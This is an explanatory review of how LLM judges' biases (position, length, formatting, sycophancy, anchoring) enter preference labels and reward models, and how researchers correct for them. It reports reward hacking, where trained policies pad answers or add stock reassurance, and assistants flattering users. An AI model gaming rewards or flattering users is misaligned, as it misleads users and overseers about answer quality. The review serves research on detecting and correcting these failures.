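# Cognitive biases in language model preference judgments, and how preference data and rewards are corrected for them

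## How a judgment between two answers becomes training data

Developers train the language models behind chatbots and other AI assistants in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then trains on examples of good answers. In many cases, the next stage uses comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label, and the prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair. People supplied the early labels, but language models now do much of this work. A model that compares or scores answers is called a judge.

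A judge's choices can depend on things that don't affect which answer is better, such as the order of the answers, their length, or a score that happens to appear earlier in the prompt. Because these choices are used as training data, the next model can learn the same biases.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example simple enough to follow through the whole process. The question is whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. One answer correctly gives 0.9, while the other gives 0.11 and cites a "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)".

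### From two answers to a label

Comparisons won out over scores because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful. Their labelers picked the best of four texts. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so human labels are noisy even apart from any bias.

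Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced some human labellers with a language model. The researchers showed the model a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them, such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" They took the probability the model gave to each letter and rescaled the two to sum to one, so 0.6 on (A) and 0.2 on (B) would become a label of 0.75 in favour of (A). These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers used 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. AI feedback means labels or scores from a judge that are used in training.

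Developers now routinely use language models to label preference pairs. *Jais 2* (2026) presents an Arabic-centred model family whose developers assembled more than 200,000 preference pairs and had a leading language model pick the preferred responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two kinds of label in the preference data for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. For about 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose among answers from a pool of 23 open models. For another 125,000, the answer from a large model was labelled better and the answer from a very small model worse, without a judge looking at either.

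A judge can evaluate answers without comparing them. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lists scores, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice selections, and it separates comparison prompts that force a choice from those that allow a tie. The format matters later because a bias that moves a score by half a point may or may not change the verdict in a comparison.

### From labels to a reward

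A few hundred thousand labels cover a tiny share of the answers a model could write. To get a score for any answer, developers usually fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. The link between these numbers and the labels is an old statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

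where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Put differently, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices more probable. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. In the example, training on a label for the plain answer, "0.9", raises its reward and lowers that of the answer with the citation. A label for the other answer does the reverse. Over many such pairs, the reward model may learn to reward or penalize citations themselves.

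Random noise and bias affect the fitted rewards differently. If labelers split at random over two equally good answers, the fitted rewards come out equal. If the answers are equally good but labelers choose the longer one 73% of the time, the fit gives the longer answer a lead of one point, exactly as it would for a real difference in quality. More labels of the same kind make both estimates more precise, but they don't correct the bias.

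Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizing models on 60,000 human comparisons. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries that people had written. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Another possible explanation they gave was that the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying.

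### From the reward to a trained model

The last step trains the language model itself, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without correction, the policy will drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. For example, with too much training, the *Constitutional AI* models began to add stock reassurance to most replies to hostile prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

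The usual brake is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let π be the policy and π₀ the frozen copy of the model from which training began. The policy maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

over the answers y that it writes. The second term grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would seldom have written, and β sets how much that costs. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty for several reasons: it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, it preserves variety, and it keeps the text coherent. They also saw the price of loosening it, since policies that moved further from the start earned more reward with less natural text.

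How much protection does this give against a biased reward? The answer comes from the exact solution of the problem, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to another use:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Say the reward model gives any answer with a citation an undeserved 0.2 points. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of such an answer against an equally good one without a citation by exp(2), or about 7.4. A larger β shrinks the factor and also shrinks the effect of the deserved points. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches the same view by analysis: the penalty limits how much a policy changes and leaves the direction of the change open. Other brakes exist. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*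 (2026) reports training runs that drop the KL penalty altogether and instead steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, where hacking often occurs.

Rafailov and colleagues used the solution to remove the separate reward model. Solve the equation for r, and the reward of an answer becomes β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

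−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders against the label. All pairs start with equal weight. Later, the most heavily weighted pairs are those whose labels contradict what the policy has learned from the other pairs, and these may well include pairs that the judge labeled incorrectly.

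DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and remains in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, still describes it as the preference stage. Researchers dispute whether DPO always reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) holds that the two match only under certain conditions. A result in *Olmo 3* (2025) is more relevant to bias. When the developers trained an early version of their model to imitate the chosen answers, its benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to contrast answers from the same strong model with those of a much weaker one, the average rose to 72.9. The useful signal came from the differences between the two answers, which can include length or tone as easily as correctness.

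### Bias and error

A wrong label can have two quite different origins, and Zhou and colleagues draw the line formally, as the basis for a benchmark of judges. A judge receives an instruction I, a set of answers R, and a context C, meaning everything else in the prompt. Each answer has some task-related quality Q, and each also has features Z that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone or formatting. Ideally the verdict depends on quality alone:

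J(I, R, C) = f(Q).

In practice, the verdict is f(Q, Z, C). If changes in Z or C systematically shift the verdict while Q stays fixed, the judge shows a judgment bias. If the judge misjudges Q because it lacks the necessary knowledge or reasoning ability, it makes a judgment error.

Their example of an error concerns the square root of 36. One answer gives 6, and the other gives 7, explaining just as confidently that 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that picks the second answer has failed at arithmetic, which can happen without any irrelevant feature influencing it. In the comparison of 0.9 and 0.11, a judge shows a bias if it picks the right answer when both are plain but switches to the wrong one when that answer carries a citation. The citation is the cue that causes the switch.

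Error and bias both lead a judge to choose the wrong answer, so distinguishing them requires a second verdict on a version without the cue. The definition of bias also depends on first deciding what counts as irrelevant. A citation to a real and relevant source is evidence, and a longer answer may be more complete, so an experimenter who tries to change only length has to show that quality stayed the same. The two failures are not fully independent in practice, because a judge that cannot tell which decimal is larger has little except the citation to go on. The distinction is still useful because more knowledge is the natural remedy for error, but a judge with plenty of knowledge may still favour the answer it reads first.

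Most of the biases researchers have studied involve a cue inside one of the answers. Length bias, or verbosity bias, favours an answer because it is longer. Authority bias favours one that cites sources, real or not. Beauty bias favours attractive formatting, such as headings and bold type. Assertiveness bias favours confident wording over hedged wording, and concreteness bias favours specific figures and technical terms. Sycophancy in a judge is a preference for answers that agree with the user or flatter them. Gender and race biases are changes in the verdict when the writer's gender or race is stated.

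Other biases come from cues outside the answers. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of its place in the prompt, and one with bandwagon bias favours the answer that most people are said to prefer. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Anchoring, which has the longest history of these biases, pulls a judgment towards a value or verdict seen beforehand.

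### Anchoring, and what "cognitive" means here

The classic demonstration comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to an estimate. Although the number was plainly irrelevant, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

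Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the value in front of them, move in the right direction, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. When high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product, those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The first few multiplications give a larger result in the descending version, and both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

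Language models show a similar pull towards earlier numbers, both when they estimate quantities and when they grade answers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) refers to "functional analogs" of human cognitive biases. The caution is right, because calling anchoring in a model a cognitive bias only describes a pattern in its outputs, in which the answer moves towards the earlier number when that number is changed and the rest is held fixed. Insufficient adjustment is a claim about how people arrive at an estimate. A model could produce the same pattern in another way, for instance because numbers in its training text tend to resemble the numbers just before them. A remedy that helps people adjust further might then do nothing for the model.

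## Position bias and swapping the answers, from 2023

By early 2023 there were many chat assistants but no cheap, reliable way to rank them. Multiple-choice benchmark scores did not reliably distinguish a base model from a tuned one that people strongly preferred, and human ratings were slow and expensive. When Vicuna, an open chatbot, was released, Vicuna's developers had GPT-4 score its answers against those of other models, and the method spread quickly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and compared it systematically with human preferences. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with these people in 85% of the comparisons where both picked a winner,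 while people agreed with one another in 81%.

Those figures exclude every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. When these are counted as ties and ordinary ties are included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

### Reversed verdicts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had shown shortly before, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, that swapping two answers often changed which one won. They took answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to 80 questions and had a judge score both answers from 1 to 10, once in each order. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 2.5% and 82.5%. GPT-4's result changed with the order on 37 of the 80 questions and ChatGPT's on 66, although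 the prompt for both included an instruction not to let the order affect their judgment.

In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave 80 pairs of very similar answers, some hard even for people to tell apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%. All three mostly leaned towards the first answer, which Claude-v1 favoured in 75.0% of cases.

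The order of the answers matters more when they are closer in quality. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on only 5.0% of the questions when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts were 98.8% consistent when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on mathematics and coding comparisons to 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities.

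Which position a judge will favour is much harder to predict. ChatGPT tended to choose the second answer in one of these studies, while GPT-3.5, the model behind it, tended to choose the first in the other, under a different prompt. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so on 56%, nearly always the second. They suggested that more capable models judge content more faithfully, but *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023), which tested the FlanT5 and Llama 2 families, reports more bias in larger models than in smaller ones. In that study, changing the prompt raised the share of cases in which one Llama 2 model chose the first summary from 17% to 56%. A correction that assumes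 a fixed preference for the first position would therefore make some judges worse.

### Asking in both orders

Zheng and colleagues called the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and declared a win only if the same answer won both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie. Their alternative used one call per comparison, with the answers in random order, and relied on a large number of comparisons to balance out position bias.

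Researchers using AI feedback needed labels for training, so they often averaged the judge's outputs over the two orders instead. Lee and colleagues averaged its soft labels this way and trained a reward model on the result. *HRLAIF* (2024) similarly has the judge score both answers in each order and picks the answer with the higher average.

These rules can treat the same pair very differently. Suppose a judge's assessment of quality favours answer A by 0.4 in log-odds, so without position bias it would prefer A with probability 0.60. The judge also adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. With A first, the log-odds for A are 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and the judge prefers A with probability σ(1.4) = 0.80. With A second, they are 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the judge prefers A with probability 0.35.

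| Procedure | Label for A | Lead in reward that the label implies |
|---|---|---|
| One order, A first | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| One order, A second | 0.35 | −0.6 |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | tie | 0, or the pair is dropped |
| Both orders, probabilities averaged | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Both orders, log-odds averaged | 0.60 | 0.4 |

When position bias outweighs the difference in quality between two answers, judging them in only one order records the first answer as the winner. The harm depends on how the developer chose the order. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't learn a preference for the first position. If the order is random, the all-or-nothing labels on many such pairs split evenly, and the reward model misses the better answer's small advantage. A non-random order does more damage. For example, a script that always lists the larger model's answer first would give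 that model's style an undeserved bonus, which the reward model can learn.

The tie rule gives no winner here. Over a whole dataset, it keeps pairs whose difference in quality is larger than the position bonus and discards the closer ones. This is safe but wastes data, and a loss such as DPO's, which needs a chosen and a rejected answer, can't use a tie. The rule can also exaggerate the lead. If the judge samples its verdict from its probabilities instead of always giving the more likely one, the two verdicts agree on 41% of pairs like this one, and A wins 69% of those. That corresponds to a lead of 0.8, twice the real one.

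Averaging the probabilities keeps the pair and gets the direction of the preference right, but slightly understates its size. Averaging the log-odds recovers 0.4 exactly, but only because the example adds the same position bonus in both orders, which a real judge may not do.

Both rules double the number of calls. Wang and colleagues compared swapping the answers with simply asking more often. Six GPT-4 judgments per question without balanced orders matched the majority view of three human annotators 60.9% of the time, and three in each order matched it 62.5% of the time. For ChatGPT, balancing the orders raised agreement from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains amount to one to three of the 80 questions. Having GPT-4 explain before scoring had already raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 56.5% at no extra cost. Disagreements between judgments were also useful for choosing which questions to give to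 people. When people took over the 20% with the most mixed verdicts, GPT-4's accuracy reached 73.8%, slightly above the 71.7% of an average annotator.

Another option is to add examples of good judgments to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% this way, but the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive, and the same examples made GPT-3.5 favor the second answer instead of the first.

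### Place or label

Most prompts label the first answer "A", so a judge that seems to favor the first position may instead favor the letter, which is called label-token bias. Zheng and colleagues found a case of this when they renamed the assistants in their prompt. Claude-v1's preference for the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2% of pairs, and its consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%.

*CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of place from the effect of the letter by swapping labels as well as texts. This gives four versions of each prompt, since either text can come first and the first text can carry either letter. Suppose the bonus of 1.0 in the example consists of 0.7 for first place and 0.3 for the letter "A". If answer A moves to second place but keeps its letter, its log-odds fall from 1.4 to 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0. Half of that drop, 0.7, is the bonus for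 place, and the remaining 0.3 of the original bonus is for the letter. An ordinary swap changes both place and letter, so averaging over it cancels their combined effect without showing how much each contributed.

*CalibraEval* then uses these swaps to correct the judge's probabilities without any human labels. For each pair in a sample, the method records three probabilities of the letter "A": s₀ in the default prompt, s₁ when the two texts change places but keep their letters, and s₂ when the texts change places under fixed letters. It then looks for a function g that turns observed probabilities into corrected ones by minimizing the sum over all pairs of

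[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]².

The first term is small when the corrected preference stays with the same text as the letters change, and the second is small when the preference doesn't depend on the text's position. A function that always returned 0.5 would make both terms small, so the third term, with λ set to 0.5, rewards distinguishing between the two texts. The function must also never turn a higher observed probability into a lower corrected one. The algorithm sorts all the observed probabilities, adjusts the size of the steps between them by gradient descent, and fits a rising line through the results so that it can correct new values.

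In the example, the letter "A" gets a probability of 0.80 in the default prompt and 0.65 when it labels the other text. These add up to 1.45 but should add up to 1. A function that lowers 0.80 to 0.60 and 0.65 to 0.40 corrects the sum and recovers the judge's preference based on quality. But a function that returned 0.90 and 0.10 would correct the sum just as well. The objective measures only consistency, so it can't determine how strong the preference should be.

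Li and colleagues tested six judges on three benchmarks and measured agreement across the swaps with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with known better answers, the correction raised ChatGPT's kappa from 20.1 to 32.0 and its accuracy from 65.3% to 67.1%. GPT-4o's kappa rose only from 82.6 to 83.3. An older method called PriDe, which divides out an estimated preference for each letter, helped several weaker judges but slightly lowered GPT-4o's average. Telling the judge to ignore order and labels reduced average agreement for five of the six. Estimating the correction from a tenth of the data gave ChatGPT more than 85% of the full improvement. The correction requires access to the judge's probabilities.

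### Judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench comparisons in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one place departed from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, for which one place therefore won about 69% of the time. Repeating the question is no check. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both highly repeatable and both strongly biased. Among the newest judges, position bias has almost vanished, though not among models that return only probabilities, according to Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*

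Low position bias on a standard benchmark doesn't carry over to every task, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On pairs of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent results for the same model. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini, at 0.047 on MT-Bench, gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long answers in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising, and on average 31.4% of their decisions did not stay with the same answer after the swap. Part of the contrast comes from the measures, since flips towards first and second place cancel in the MT-Bench figure. That can't explain the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose flips nearly all favoured the second summary.

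Close pairs remain the most likely explanation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 news articles at nearly equal length, then forced four judges from 2024 and 2025 to choose between the summaries in each pair. Swapping the order flipped the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article was above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs. It leaned towards the second when the article was below them, which a fixed preference for first or last place can't explain.

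Letting the judge answer "equal", with no other change, increased disagreement between the orders in six of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement rose from 53% to 70% with the article first, even though it almost never used the option. When the judge also had to write an analysis of each summary and then compare the summaries on one criterion at a time, disagreement fell by 44% to 65% relative to using the same criteria without the option or the analysis. However, only 9% to 29% of comparisons ended with the same winner in both orders, which leaves few labels for training.

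For ranking, this loss may matter little. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compares judges' rankings of texts with teachers' views of which are easier to read. It also finds position bias mostly in close pairs, and finds that overall consistency only weakly predicts ranking quality. A ranking can draw on many comparisons of the same text, but a preference dataset often has one label per pair, and each wrong label enters the training loss. Swapping therefore remains common, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still counts a win only when both orders agree.

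### Biases that move with the answer

Swapping the answers reveals only bias tied to their position. It doesn't correct a judge that lacks the knowledge to choose. The mathematics verdicts that Zheng and colleagues found highly consistent were often wrong, and in a separate test GPT-4 accepted an incorrect solution in 14 of 20 trials. Swapping also doesn't correct a preference for length, confidence or citations. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the reward from an AI judge as R*(x) + δ(x), the true reward plus a bias that depends on the input. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce δ, and neither does swapping if the bias comes from the answer itself.

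Suppose answer A in the example also contains a fake citation, which adds 0.7 to the judge's log-odds for A. The log-odds are now 2.1 when A is first and 0.1 when it is second. Averaging them removes the position bonus and leaves a lead of 1.1, of which only 0.4 comes from quality. The tie rule does no better. Without the citation, it would have set the pair aside as too close to call, but now it records a consistent win because A wins in both orders.

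## How length, lists and flattery pass from labels into rewards, from 2023

A reward model can learn to give higher scores for any feature that appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. The feature may be more common because the labellers, human or model, favour it, or only because the better answers came from a source that writes in that style.

### Longer answers

Researchers had noticed for some time that models wrote longer answers after reinforcement learning, and mostly attributed this to the algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it to the reward models. They used three datasets whose labels came from very different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to general questions, in which people chose the better answer. The Stack Exchange dataset has 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs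 of dialogue replies that were labelled without being compared, because a model wrote the worse reply in each pair under an extra instruction, such as to be unhelpful.

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained a small Llama model to increase its reward. The reward rose, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the improvement within each bin. Improvement within bins made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already near the length limit. The rest came from answers moving into longer bins.

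They then threw away the reward model and used a formula that looks only at length,

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target, 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model's answers. On WebGPT the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD it won 64% against 63%.

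The simulated annotators may have a length bias of their own, but that can't be the whole explanation, and some of the extra length was probably useful. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer texts on WebGPT than the length-only policy did (141 tokens against 118), but these won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive content.

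The learned rewards correlated strongly with length (0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD), although longer answers were preferred only slightly more often in the labels. Balancing the pairs by length removed the correlation on WebGPT, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On RLCD, balancing only lowered the correlation to 0.62, so the surplus of longer preferred answers can't have been its only cause there.

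### Agreeing with the user

Flattery is harder to count than tokens. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first showed that five AI assistants adjusted their answers to the user. A wrong answer that the user suggested, while admitting to being unsure, lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The researchers then looked for a cause in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature counted:

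P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. α is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward written as a sum over named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. In line with this, optimizing answers against the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. Sharma and colleagues also prompted the same preference model with a dialogue in which the user asks for truthful answers. Selecting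 the best of many samples with this version gave more truthful answers than selecting with the ordinary one, so the preference model could identify more truthful answers than it normally rewarded.

The study did not establish how much of the agreement was deserved, since a reply should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model grade both the user's claim and the replies to it in three human-labelled datasets. In HH-RLHF, the chosen reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, the gap was 8.6 points. In Community Alignment, which was built to capture diverse values and has annotators from five countries, it was 1.5 points.

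Much of this was harmless. For valid factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. So some people clearly reward flattery in some settings, but not everyone does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that preferring agreement carries a risk even when the user is right. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

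The differences may depend on who does the labelling. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares any misconception the prompt contains. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but HH-RLHF fits less well, since its crowdworkers were supposed to choose as if they had written the requests.

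### Leanings of judges and of answer sources

The problem remains when a model replaces the annotators. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting in several preference datasets. In pairs that Chatbot Arena visitors judged, lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the others, and bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%. In pairs that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, lists appeared in 61.7% of the preferred answers and 50.0% of the others, and bold text appeared in 42.8% and 16.8%.

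The two sets contain different answers, so this is only a rough comparison of people with GPT-4. A cleaner test compared 200 answers containing each kind of formatting with otherwise identical copies without it. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75%, and the version with a list 75.75%, with ties counted as half.

The judge's instructions also affect how biased the labels are. UltraFeedback, another dataset with GPT-4 labels, favours bold text much less (it appears in 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 scored qualities such as truthfulness and honesty separately, and the average score decided the label. Instructions can also increase bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge whose rubric stressed values such as supportiveness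 and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubric played down the same values. They had searched for 20 values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions.

The third source of bias is labeling answers by how they were produced, without a judge or annotator. RLCD labels a reply by the instruction used to generate it, and half of the Olmo 3 preference data labels an answer by the size of the model that wrote it. Any difference in style between the two sources is then correlated with the label. Suppose a strong model uses a list in 60% of its answers and a weak model in 40%, independently of each other, and the strong model's answer always counts as better. Only the strong model's answer has a list in 36% of pairs, and only the weak model's does in 16%. When exactly one answer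 has a list, that answer therefore wins 69% of the time. A reward model would be trained on a clear preference for lists, although no annotator or judge expressed one.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a separate reward model, FsfairX, to check the labels in five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the human-rated HelpSteer, its scores matched the recorded choice on only 70% to 80% of pairs. The mismatches can't all be counted as labelling mistakes, because FsfairX favoured the version of an answer with bold text 95.5% of the time in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

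### Changing one feature at a time

All these counts come from ordinary data, where the feature may occur together with real quality. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided this problem by using counterfactual pairs for five features: length, structure (meaning lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, then rewrote it to exaggerate one feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. Rewriting can have side effects, such as smoother wording, which would be mistaken for an effect of length if the rewrite were compared with the original. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the exaggerated answer to remove the feature. The comparison is between the two rewrites, so side effects of rewriting affect both.

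There were 100 pairs per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". For vagueness, they used mostly research questions about language processing, where a good answer has to be specific. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, and three of the researchers judged those for vagueness. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, an open collection of preference data, and three language models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

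Two measures summarize the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. Skew alone doesn't show that a model departs from human preferences, because people may like the exaggerated feature too.

For lists, the reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and people did so about as often, with miscalibration of only around 13%. For length, the skew was 60.1% for the reward models and 33.7% for people. For jargon, it was 47.5% and 20.9%, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Unrelated choices made at those rates would have disagreed on about 49%, so the reward models' choices on jargon gave no useful indication of what people preferred.

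Miscalibration for vagueness was also above 50%. Vagueness fits the definition of a judgment bias less well than the others, because the rewriting removes detail, which makes the answer worse. A reward model that scores the vague version higher may be measuring quality incorrectly.

The reward models favoured sycophantic answers no more than people did, but the three judge models chose them in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human labels with AI feedback could therefore increase the bias towards sycophantic answers.

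Across the five features, the reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4%. Some of that is noise in the human verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues report annotator agreement of 71.9% for length. A two-to-one vote counts as two-thirds agreement, so only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote. For vagueness, agreement was 85.7% and more than half of the votes were unanimous, which makes the human benchmark much more reliable for that feature.

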